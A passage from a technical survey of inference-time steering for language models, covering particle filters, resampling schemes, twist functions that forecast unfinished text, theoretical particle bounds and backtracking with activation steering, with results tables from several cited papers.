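The filter also avoids duplicates. It extends several copies of each text, then reduces the pool to its original size without choosing any extended copy twice. It always keeps the copies with the largest weights and selects some of the lighter ones at random, with corrected weights. The paper includes demonstrations but no benchmark results.

Loula and colleagues provided the benchmarks two years later. They tested four tasks, each with a check that can run on unfinished output:

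- **Goal inference:** writing a formal description of an agent's goal. The check simulates a known plan and tests whether its result fits the goal written so far.
- **Molecules:** writing the formula of a drug-like molecule. The check is a program that validates partial formulas.
- **Data science:** writing Python code. The check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors.
- **SQL:** writing a database query. The check tests whether each column belongs to the table that the query names.

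The proposal was the base model with a mask that enforced the output's grammar, except in data science. The data science runs used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the others used an 8-billion-parameter one. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure drug-likeness. All methods below the second row used ten particles.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
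|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, weights and check | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Full filter | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

The last two rows differ only in resampling, which raised the score by 0.16 on goal inference, 0.17 on molecules and 0.06 on data science, and made no difference on SQL. Correcting the weights for the mask helped less, and mainly on SQL. On goal inference, the corrected weights did not help by themselves (0.083), but the score rose to 0.401 when the filter used them during generation. Adding the simulation check raised it to 0.419, an increase within the margin of error.

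Resampling also reduced the number of particles needed. All results in the next table come from 8-billion-parameter models, so the data science scores are lower. Both methods use the weights, the check and, where there is one, the mask.

| Method | Particles | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 5 | 0.216 | 0.411 | 0.204 | 0.611 |
| No resampling | 50 | 0.393 | 0.389 | 0.218 | 0.626 |
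| Resampling | 5 | 0.319 | 0.552 | 0.224 | 0.620 |
| Resampling | 10 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.285 | 0.620 |
| Resampling | 50 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.292 | 0.622 |

Five particles with resampling did about as well as 50 without it, or better, on every task except goal inference, which needed ten. Goal inference was also the only task that improved much beyond ten particles. Five to ten is therefore a reasonable starting point, and a short trial with more will show whether more particles improve the results for the task at hand.

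The filter could also make up for a smaller model. On molecules, a 1-billion-parameter model with the full filter scored 0.517, while the 8-billion-parameter model without it scored 0.132. On SQL, however, the small model scored only 0.348, compared with 0.531 for the larger one. The checks took little time, from 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules to 31 milliseconds for SQL. A language model acting as judge would take longer.

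Loula and colleagues also tested the 2023 paper's duplicate-free resampling on SQL. It scored 0.607 with the equivalent of 15 particles, compared with 0.620 for ordinary resampling with 10. The margins of error overlap, so the test shows no clear difference.

To test whether these gains come from better sampling of σ, the team estimated how close each method's output was to σ on one representative problem per task. Resampling brought the output significantly closer on goal inference and data science, but not on molecules, where it had raised the score most. On three tasks, the weights of the final texts had correlations of about 0.8 with their scores. On data science the correlation was only 0.37, so drawing a program by weight will often return a wrong one even when the pool contains a correct one.

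None of these scores measures prose. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking distorts code less than natural language, which would explain why the weight corrections added so little. If so, the corrections should matter more for ordinary text, but these tasks cannot confirm that. The closest evidence on prose is still the grammar experiment with the tutoring model.

### When early scores are wrong

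A particle filter selects many times, so it can change the output much more than best-of-N with the same number of texts. Best-of-8 can multiply a text's probability by eight at most. In the example with five polite sentences, the filter makes polite replies 31 times as likely, because each round of copying multiplies the effect of the previous ones. Incoherent text that scores highly becomes more likely in the same way. If the behaviour classifier can give incoherent text high scores, the potential should also include a coherence score, for instance by multiplying it with the behaviour score.

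A scorer can also be overconfident early in a text. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, using filters that solve mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores partial solutions. The first steps of a solution reveal little about whether the answer will be right, so their scores should be cautious and similar. But the reward model scored partial solutions higher than their eventual success justified, and the scores differed enough to concentrate the weight on a few texts. The filter copied those texts, deleted solutions that might have succeeded, and often settled on a wrong approach. The plain filter also tended to produce shorter answers.

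In the example with four texts, suppose that text 4's score of 0.06 was a mistake and should have stayed at 0.6. Systematic resampling deletes the text 77% of the time, and no later score can bring it back. Early errors do further damage in Giannone and colleagues' filters, because their target multiplies the scores from all the steps instead of replacing each score with the next. An inflated early score therefore still counts after later scores show that it was too high.

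Their remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the weights when too few texts hold most of the weight. It applies during the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most K/2:

1. Compute a temperature, (K/ESS) · (1 − t/T), where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps.
2. Raise every weight to the power of 1/temperature.
3. Resample with the flattened weights.

In the example, the temperature a quarter of the way through the text is (4/1.69) · 0.75 = 1.77. This lowers the expected number of copies of text 1 from 3.0 to 2.2 and raises that of text 4 from 0.23 to 0.50. However, if the weights are equal after resampling, as in the basic procedure, this flattening means the filter no longer samples from its original target.

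The results favour annealing, but unevenly. On 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, the annealed filter solved 85 and the plain one 77 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was a single problem (91 against 90). The clearest effect came on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Maximum length | Best-of-N | Plain filter | Annealed filter |
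|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 13.3% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| 12,000 tokens | 28.8% | 26.6% | 38.9% |

At the longer length, the plain filter did slightly worse than best-of-N, which never discards anything early. The paper reports that annealing helps most with few particles, but in its AIME 2024 results for two other models, the plain filter beats the annealed one when the average gives more weight to small numbers of particles. The scores are 7.0% to 5.6% for one model and 18.1% to 16.1% for the other.

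All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where success means a correct final answer, so it bears only indirectly on steering. The problem may be milder for a trait such as politeness, which is already visible in the first sentence. It should be just as serious for behaviours that depend on the ending, such as whether a story ends hopefully.

Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, replace the reward model with the base model's own uncertainty and favour texts whose recent tokens had low entropy. These scores have no fixed range, and one text can easily take all the weight. The team prevents this by subtracting the mean of the current scores and dividing by their standard deviation before computing the weights, but this also stretches tiny, meaningless differences to the same size as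 large ones. On hard mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on average. It looks risky for open-ended prose, because a text stuck in a loop has very low entropy and would probably receive a high weight.

The same paper includes one of the few results outside mathematics and code. On difficult medical questions, a related filter with eight particles improved answers by up to 26.5% and outperformed 32 independent samples. However, the filter used a second copy of the model that had seen guidance such as the expert grading criteria. This copy helped write the opening tokens and set the weights, so the gain reflects that extra information as well as the resampling.

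### Detecting and limiting the loss of diversity

A filter's weights can help predict when it will fail. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that a run was much more likely to give a wrong answer if its ESS, as a share of the number of particles, had fallen low at any point. Their method, Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo, also adapts the particles to the difficulty of the problem. On MATH500, it reached 80.6% accuracy with a budget of 128 times ordinary generation. The slowest 5% of problems took at least 74 seconds, compared with 1,318 seconds for a method that repeatedly revises one text.

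Giannone and colleagues likewise found that runs with a higher ESS solved more problems. Neither finding proves that a low ESS causes failures, since hard problems could cause both. For steering, the minimum ESS is still worth logging because it takes almost no computation, and a user could rerun the prompts where it fell lowest. It has not been tested as a predictor of incoherent or off-target prose. A high ESS doesn't always mean that steering is working, since a scorer that gives every text the same score keeps the ESS at its maximum without steering the output.

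The final ESS of a run is less informative than the lowest ESS during the run. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports final values of 2.65 to 3.52 with four particles and takes them as a sign that the texts did not collapse. But the ESS returns to its maximum at every resampling, so a high final value may only mean that the filter resampled recently.

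A more direct measure is the number of original texts that still have descendants. In *Power-SMC*, one resampling typically left descendants of only about 14 of 64 texts, and later rounds can only reduce that number. Lindsten's university lecture *Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2025) calls this path degeneracy and treats it as a standard weakness of particle filters. A user who needs one reply may not notice it, but texts from one run often share an opening, so a user who wants ten different replies would do better to run the filter ten times.

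Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, published in September 2026, try to keep more lines alive by letting the weights stay unequal after resampling. They use an existing scheme called Chopthin, which limits only the ratio η between the largest and the smallest weight. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, it computes a cut-off a and treats each text according to its weight w:

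- If w is below a, the text survives with probability w/a and receives weight a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the text passes through unchanged.
- If w is higher, the text is split into several copies that share its weight.

The cut-off is set so that the expected number of texts remains K. In the example with four texts, the cut-off is 0.126 when η = 5.83, the value Ahmadi and colleagues chose.

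| Text | Share of weight | Expected copies, systematic | Expected copies, Chopthin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 3.02 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 0.23 | 0.45 |

On average, 2.9 of the four original texts survive under Chopthin and 2.0 under systematic resampling. Chopthin leaves the target distribution unchanged because each copy of a duplicated text carries less weight. It also guarantees a minimum ESS, which is 13.2 with 32 particles. With this η, the guarantee adds nothing below eight particles, because the ESS is always at least 1.

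Ahmadi and colleagues compared the two schemes with three models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and code. With Chopthin, the final pool contained at least one correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But when the filter drew one text by weight, as in the basic procedure, Chopthin was more accurate in only seven combinations, less accurate in six and equal in two. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from a majority vote among the distinct texts. A vote needs answers that match exactly or can be judged equivalent, which is rare in open-ended replies, so the benefit is unproven for steered prose.

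These experiments also had a different target from σ. They sampled texts in proportion to the square of their base-model probability and did not enforce any behaviour.

Other recent methods restore variety after resampling or widen the choice of texts to copy. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow resampling with Metropolis–Hastings moves, which propose a change to a text and accept or reject it by a rule that preserves the target. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) addresses the loss of lineages in diffusion language models. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) keeps earlier, shorter versions of the texts available for copying, so the filter can recover from a poor opening by returning to a point before the mistake.

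## Twist functions that score unfinished text

Some behaviours, such as a happy ending to a story, show only at the end of a text. If the potential can score only finished texts, all partial texts keep equal weights until the last step. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, points out that standard sequential Monte Carlo then has no guidance along the way and reduces to importance sampling. Scoring an unfinished text as though it were complete can be even worse, since a gloomy opening may lead to a happy ending. The filter needs a forecast of the finished text's potential, which a twist function ψ provides.

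### The ideal twist

The best possible twist, ψ*, is the average potential of all the ways in which the base model might finish the text:

ψ*(s₁ … s_t) = Σ p0(s_t₊₁ … s_T | s₁ … s_t) · φ(s₁ … s_T)

For a yes/no potential, this is the chance that the base model, without any further steering, would complete the text successfully. Zhao and colleagues prove that ψ* is ideal in a precise sense. Multiplying an opening's base-model probability by ψ* gives the share of texts from σ that begin with that opening:

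σ(s₁ … s_t) = p0(s₁ … s_t) · ψ*(s₁ … s_t) / Z

The values at neighbouring steps obey a recursion, because the forecast before a token is the average of the forecasts after it:

ψ*(s₁ … s_t) = Σ p0(s_t₊₁ | s₁ … s_t) · ψ*(s₁ … s_t₊₁)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. For a finished text ψ* equals φ, and for the empty text it equals Z.

In the particle filter, ψ takes the place of the score for unfinished text. If the base model generates the tokens, each step before the last multiplies a text's weight by ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}, and the last step multiplies it by φ/ψ_{T−1}.

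### A story with two sentences

In this invented example, a two-sentence story must end happily. The base model uses two openings equally often, and a sentiment classifier can rate the opening without the ending.

| Opening | Sentiment so far | Chance of a happy ending (ψ*) | Share of openings under σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The team lost its first ten matches." | 0.1 | 0.6 | 75% |
| "The team won its first ten matches." | 0.9 | 0.2 | 25% |

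Here Z is 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.4. With the ideal twist, the first step multiplies the weight of a losing opening by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and that of a winning opening by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

A filter with four particles starts with two copies of each opening and applies systematic resampling after the first sentence. The result depends on the score it uses:

| Score used for resampling | Copies of the losing opening | Chance that at least one story ends happily |
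|---|---|---|
| Ideal twist | 3 | 95% |
| No resampling | 2 | 90% |
| Sentiment so far | 0.4 on average | 67% |

Resampling based on the sentiment so far removes the losing opening from the pool in 60% of runs, even though that opening is three times as likely to lead to a happy ending. Resampling with this score is worse than not resampling at all.

### Writing the forecast as a program

A person can write the twist by hand when a behaviour has visible early signs. In the grammar experiments, McCurdy and colleagues combined their strict check of finished replies with a fast check of unfinished ones. For the construction "enjoy" plus an -ing verb, the fast check imposed a penalty that shrank once "enjoy" appeared. To cover more constructions, they had GPT-5.4 write the programs, then corrected common coding errors with a script and revised eight programs by hand.

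They compared the result with an earlier study that used FUDGE, which trains a classifier for each construction to predict from an unfinished sentence whether the finished one will contain it. FUDGE uses these predictions while writing a single text, whereas the particle filter divides its computation among several. Both studies asked Llama 3.1 8B to reply to a conversation using one to six constructions. A language model rated the quality of the replies.

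| Method | Target constructions present | Appropriateness | Content richness | Grammatical correctness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, 1 particle (no selection) | 49.2% | 4.12 | 3.11 | 4.56 | 4.20 |
| Filter, 8 particles | 71.6% | 3.94 | 3.05 | 4.46 | 4.04 |
| Filter, 32 particles | 78.1% | 3.94 | 3.03 | 4.50 | 4.02 |
| Earlier study, no steering | 53.8% | 4.45 | 4.35 | 2.90 | 4.92 |
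| FUDGE | 69.1% | 4.31 | 4.27 | 2.80 | 4.87 |
| FUDGE and fine-tuning | 68.5% | 3.45 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.13 |

The unsteered ratings differ a lot between the two studies, so it is fairer to compare the changes within each. With 32 particles, the filter raised coverage by 29 percentage points and lowered no rating by more than 0.18. FUDGE alone raised coverage by 15 points with a similar loss of quality, while adding fine-tuning lowered every rating by at least 0.79. The filter's result is some of the most direct evidence that a particle filter can enforce a behaviour in ordinary prose with little loss of quality, although grammar is an easy case.

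The extra particles also take time. In a related test with the same model, using 32 particles slowed generation to 60 words per minute, below second-language learners' estimated reading speed of 70 to 90.

### Sampling the future

A program cannot easily predict whether an unfinished story will end happily, so the filter estimates ψ* by sampling J completions, called rollouts, from the base model and averaging their potentials. The estimate is right on average and needs no training. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that its extra error, compared with the ideal twist, approaches zero as J grows.

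Rollouts require a lot of computation. Suppose there are eight particles, each reply has five sentences of 20 tokens, and each particle gets four rollouts after each of the first four sentences. The particles use 800 tokens and the rollouts use 4 · 8 · (80 + 60 + 40 + 20) = 6,400. The total of 7,200 tokens is enough to generate 72 complete drafts. Any rollout that passes is also a finished text with the behaviour, so a user who needs only one such text could often stop there.

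Using only a few rollouts also makes the forecast noisy. If an opening has a 10% chance of success, all four rollouts fail 66% of the time. The estimate is then zero, and the filter deletes a text that might have succeeded. Setting a small minimum value for ψ prevents this.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues save computation by using rollouts only when their filter tries to rewrite duplicated texts with low scores. For resampling, the filter uses scores of the text so far, which take less computation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports the same trade-off in diffusion models, where more rollouts improve the results but increase inference time proportionally. The paper's solution is to train a network that predicts the twist in a single pass.

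### Training a network to forecast

The most direct way to train such a network is regression. The trainer generates complete texts from the base model, scores each one, and fits ψ to predict the final score from every unfinished version of the text. With a squared-error loss,

(φ(s₁ … s_T) − ψ(s₁ … s_t))²

the best prediction is the average final score, which is ψ*. FUDGE uses a classification loss for yes/no outcomes and has the same ideal solution. A single text of 100 tokens provides 100 training examples, one for each length. The weakness is that almost all the labels are zero when the behaviour is rare.

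Another approach, borrowed from reinforcement learning, trains the network to satisfy the recursion. It adjusts the forecast for an unfinished text towards the average forecast one token later, and matches the final forecast to the true potential.

Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning, which compares openings from the target with openings that the current twist favours. It minimises the sum over t of KL(σ‖π_t), where π_t is the distribution of openings proportional to p0 · ψ. One round of training works as follows:

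1. Generate a batch of complete texts, using the current twist to guide the sampling.
2. Weight the texts by their true potential, with a correction for how the sampler chose them. The weighted batch approximates σ.
3. Cut the texts to each length t, and raise log ψ for the resulting openings in proportion to their weights.
4. Weight openings of the same length by the current twist instead, and lower log ψ in proportion to those weights.
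5. Repeat until the two sets of openings match.

In the story example, a twist that gives both openings the same value implies that half of all successful stories start with defeat, but the true share is 75%. The update therefore raises log ψ for the losing opening and lowers it for the winning one. Training settles when the losing opening's value is three times the winning one's, which is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying all values at one step by the same constant does not change which texts the filter selects.

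The objective uses KL(σ‖π_t) rather than the reverse because it becomes very large if the twist gives almost no weight to openings that are common under σ. Minimising it therefore discourages the filter from deleting texts that would have turned out well.

### The first experiments with learned twists

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether twists help find very rare texts. They used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and sought stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. A particle filter with learned twists sampled almost exactly from the target, but only with many particles. Letting the twist also influence the choice of each token reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude.

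The team bounded log Z from below and above to check how close the samples were to σ. The average weight in an ordinary run gives a lower bound, and a run that includes one exact sample from σ gives an upper bound. The gap between them is an upper bound on the sum of the two KL divergences between the filter's output and σ. Anyone who can obtain a few exact samples, for instance by a long run of rejection sampling, can use the same test.

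They then compared ways of training the twist on three tasks. The toxicity task now used the classifier's probability as a graded potential. In the sentiment task, the goal was to generate one-star reviews beginning "I bought this" with GPT-2 Medium. In the infilling task, the story model generated 15 tokens meant to lead naturally into ten given ones. The table shows the divergence, in nats, for single texts in which the twist influences every token. Each cell lists KL(q‖σ), which is high when the method generates texts that are rare under σ, followed by KL(σ‖q), which is high when it misses texts that are common under σ.

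| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Recursion (reinforcement learning) | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO (classifier of target and base openings) | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
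| Fine-tuning with PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

Contrastive learning gave the best twists for toxicity and sentiment, and they worked about as well as fine-tuning the model itself. SIXO gave the best twists for infilling, but fine-tuning with DPG did better, probably because exact samples from the target σ were available for training. No method came close to σ on that task. Infilling depends on a particular ending, which is much harder to predict from unfinished text than a trait that spreads through the whole text.

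These experiments showed that a network can learn useful twists. They leave open whether the steered text is coherent, because both models were small and the main comparisons measured distance from σ without rating the prose. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues later used a form of contrastive twist learning to find a model's rare undesirable outputs during training and make them less likely.

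### Rare behaviours

Contrastive learning still needs some successful texts to learn from. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied what happens when such texts are scarce. They used the same story model and toxicity classifier, and set the potential to the toxicity probability raised to the power β. At β = 1, rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of drafts, and the accepted stories had an average toxicity of only 0.38. At β = 10, the average rose to 0.91 but the acceptance rate fell to 0.06%.

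Their solution is to move the model towards the target in stages:

1. Train a twist for the base model with contrastive learning.
2. Generate texts with the twisted particle filter.
3. Fine-tune the model on those texts, so that it produces the behaviour more often.
4. Train a new twist for the fine-tuned model p_m, using p0 · φ/p_m as the potential.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The new potential in step 4 keeps the target fixed, because multiplying the potential by p_m gives p0 · φ again. The target therefore still measures fluency by the original base model's probabilities, even though another model now generates the text.

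Over two rounds, the toxicity of the generated stories approached that of σ, and the filter needed fewer particles. In tests with 50 particles, the stories came closer to the target's combination of toxicity and variety than stories from DPO and GRPO, two standard fine-tuning methods. KL(σ‖q) for single guided texts fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round and to 7.02 in the second.

Those distances are large. The acceptance rate of 0.06% gives a log(1/Z) of 7.4 nats, and accounting for the average toxicity of 0.91 puts the base model's distance from this target at 6.5 nats at most. By this measure, the guided texts were no closer to σ than unguided ones, presumably because the twist nearly ruled out some texts that σ contains. The resampling must have contributed much of the improvement. At β = 1, the same calculation gives at most 3.6 nats for the base model, compared with the 1.07 that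 Zhao and colleagues achieved with a learned twist. Twists therefore appear to work much better when about one draft in 100 succeeds than when one in 1,700 does.

Kim, Nam and Lee used a small network for the twist because the filter evaluates it at every token. A larger network might forecast better but would slow down generation.

### Reading the forecast from hidden states

A small network can forecast how unfinished text will turn out by using the representation that the language model has already computed. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (May 2026) tested this idea on maths, programming and science questions in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*. Their network takes the model's final-layer activation at the end of a block of text and predicts the results of short rollouts from that point. They trained it on 14,468 prompts and answers with rollout results. At inference time, it needs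 one quick evaluation per particle and generates no extra text.

The table shows accuracy with up to 32 particles, using no forecast, two short rollouts, or the trained network.

| Model and benchmark | No forecast | Rollouts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 62.2% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 32.3% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
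| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.1% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 35.4% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 45.4% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 51.2% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

The network beat the filter that used no forecast in eight of nine cases, though the margin could often be due to chance because each figure comes from a single run. It kept much of the benefit of rollouts while using less computation, and it outperformed them on programming.

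These experiments targeted a sharpened version of the base model, which required forecasting the probability of future text rather than a behaviour, so short rollouts were enough. Steering towards a happy ending would require rollouts that reach the end, or a score that makes sense for unfinished text. The design should still carry over to steering. The twist network would resemble the probes that some gates use, but it would have to estimate whether the finished text will show the behaviour, rather than how strongly the text shows it now.

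### What a wrong twist costs

The forecasts, like other intermediate scores, cancel over a whole text, so an inaccurate twist doesn't change the filter's final target. With enough particles, the output approaches σ as long as the twist stays above zero wherever success is still possible.

The final correction can work poorly with few particles, as the misleading sentiment score from the story example shows. A losing opening that survives resampling and leads to a happy ending gets a final factor of 1/0.1 = 10, compared with 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 for a winning one. But with only four particles, there is usually no such story to reweight. Among successful runs, 34% return a story that opens with defeat, far below the 75% under σ. The ideal twist gives 86%, so even a perfect forecast does not reproduce the target exactly with four particles.

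Small errors matter more in long texts because they compound. A forecast that is 1% too high at each of 200 steps ends up off by a factor of about 7. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) analyse the Bellman error, which measures how badly a twist violates the recursion at a single step. They prove that if this error is no more than about 1/T, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows only polynomially with the text length T. It can grow exponentially when there is no guidance before the end of the text, or when the guidance has larger errors. The polynomial result depends on resampling, because following an imperfect twist with a single text leaves an error that no amount of computation removes.

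### A bound on the number of particles

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give an explicit bound on the error of a particle filter in which the base model writes the text:

error ≤ √( H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N )

The symbols have these meanings:

- The error is the total variation distance between the filter's output and σ. An error of 0.1 means that no set of texts has a probability more than 10 percentage points away from its correct value.
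- H is the number of steps, which can be tokens or longer blocks.
- N is the number of particles, written K above.
- C_act is the largest factor by which σ raises the base model's probability of any next step. In the story example it is 5, because a happy ending has a probability of 20% after the winning opening and 100% under σ.
- C_χ² measures the error of the twist. It is an upper limit, over all steps, on the chi-squared divergence between the openings that σ contains and those that the twist favours.

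For one step, the chi-squared divergence is

Σ σ(x)² / π(x) − 1

where x runs over the openings and π is the distribution that the twist implies. It is zero for a perfect twist. In the story example, having no forecast gives 0.75²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 − 1 = 0.25. The sentiment score gives 0.75²/0.1 + 0.25²/0.9 − 1 = 4.7. The divergence is so high because the score nearly eliminates an opening that σ uses most of the time.

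The bound identifies what makes filtering difficult: long texts, steps at which the target differs sharply from the base model, and a twist that undervalues good openings. It is far too cautious to set a budget. For a 200-token text with C_act = 2, C_χ² = 1 and an error of 0.1, it requires

N = 200² · 2 · 2 / 0.1² = 16,000,000 particles

Even in easy cases, the bound guarantees accuracy only with far more particles than are needed. In the earlier example of a reply with five polite sentences, where H = 5, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 0, eight particles gave an error of about 2%, but the bound guarantees that accuracy only with at least 125,000 particles.

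Golowich and colleagues also prove that, even with a perfect twist, an ordinary particle filter can need on the order of √H particles for a text of length H. Their proof uses a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a target that makes each 1 twice as likely as a 0, so two thirds of the digits should be 1. Resampling weights each text relative to the others in the pool, so when a small pool happens to contain many 1s, each 1 gets less of an advantage. With four particles, only 62.7% of the digits are 1. Over 200 digits, that means an expected 125 1s instead of 133, a gap larger than the normal random variation of about 7. With 14 particles, roughly √200, the gap shrinks to about 2.

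A modified filter avoids this problem. It picks a text from the pool, proposes a next step, and accepts the result with probability ψ_new/(η · ψ_old), where η is large enough to keep the probability at or below one. It repeats this until the new pool is full. Acceptance no longer depends on the other texts, so a single particle samples exactly from σ when the twist is perfect. Each accepted step takes about η proposals. With an imperfect twist, any filter that selects texts without looking further ahead can need a number of particles that grows almost as fast as log H.

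### Does a better twist give better text?

To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a task whose ideal twist they could compute. They used one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The base model wrote from the first prompt, and the target was the text that the model would write from the second. The ideal twist is the probability of the text so far under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first.

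In one test, the correct task was to write a short scene, and the team corrupted the twist so that early on it favoured another style, such as a news article. Across 50 variants with 32 particles and 64 tokens, larger twist errors went with larger sampling errors. A second test used a perfect twist and varied the target style, and sampling error rose with the target's distance from the base model. Both results agree with the theory. The filter also came closer to the target than importance sampling or best-of-N. It improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, even though the chi-squared divergences were much larger than the number of particles, which confirms how cautious the bound is.

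Mathematics problems gave a different result. The team used a process reward model as the twist and ran each method 100 times on every problem in MATH500. The particle filter was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. On ten problems, the team also adjusted how sharply the reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones, and found that larger twist errors often went with higher accuracy.

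Golowich and colleagues suspect that a sharper twist removes more wrong solutions but also some correct ones that σ contains. Losing correct solutions increases the measured error but does no harm when one correct answer is enough. Similarly, missing some good replies may not matter to a user who wants a single reply with a given behaviour, but a sharper twist also amplifies the forecast's mistakes. Sharpness is therefore best tuned like a steering strength, by generating complete replies at several settings and scoring them for both behaviour and coherence.

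## Backtracking by deleting and regenerating tokens

Backtracking deletes the most recent tokens and generates them again, so it can remove a mistake that a gate would have to leave in place. It needs only one text, whereas a particle filter can replace a text that has gone wrong only if another text in the pool has done better.

### Deleting once, then steering

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, combine deletion with activation steering. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), appeared in August 2025. It uses probes that each read one attention head and learn from labelled questions and answers to tell, for example, truthful answers from false ones. For truthfulness, the team keeps the 24 heads with the most accurate probes, and each probe's weights also serve as the steering vector for its head. Generation then works like this:

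1. Generate a token without steering.
2. Once the text has at least s tokens, compute the deviation, which is one minus the average probability that the probes give to the wanted behaviour.
3. If the deviation does not exceed a threshold β, return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, delete the last s tokens and set the steering strength to α times the deviation.
5. Generate the rest of the text at that strength, with no further checks.

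With a backtracking length of s = 10 tokens, a threshold of β = 0.4 and a strength multiplier of α = 60, the deviation might first pass the threshold at token 14, where it is 0.45. FASB then keeps the first four tokens, deletes tokens 5 to 14, and generates everything from token 5 onwards with a strength of 0.45 · 60 = 27. A deviation of 0.8 would have given a strength of 48. If the final answer has 40 tokens, the model has generated 50, including the 10 that were deleted.

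The main test used LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. Two fine-tuned language models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, and the overall score is the product of the two percentages.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| Fixed steering of selected heads | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
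| FASB | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| FASB, same strength for every steered answer | – | – | 82.1 |
| FASB without deletion | – | – | 62.1 |
| Strength set from the question alone | – | – | 72.6 |

Deletion accounts for most of FASB's advantage. Making the steering strength proportional to the deviation helped on multiple-choice questions, but a constant strength scored slightly higher on written answers. A simpler version, which replaces the trained probes with the average activations of good and bad answers, scored 83.9 and kept informativeness at 95.0.

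The threshold experiments suggest a plainer reading of these results. They record where in the answer FASB detected a deviation:

| Threshold β | Tokens 0–10 | Tokens 10–20 | Tokens 20–50 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 304 | 94 | 9 | 80.6 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 159 | 75 | 78.4 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 109 | 222 | 63.3 |

Checking starts at token 10, so a detection in the first column deletes the whole answer. At the best threshold, this happened in three quarters of the recorded cases, so FASB was mostly discarding the first ten tokens and steering from the start. With a threshold of zero, which restarts nearly every answer, the score was still 78.2. Leaving good answers unsteered therefore added only about two points. The rest of the gain came from steering the opening words, which often determine whether a short answer is true.

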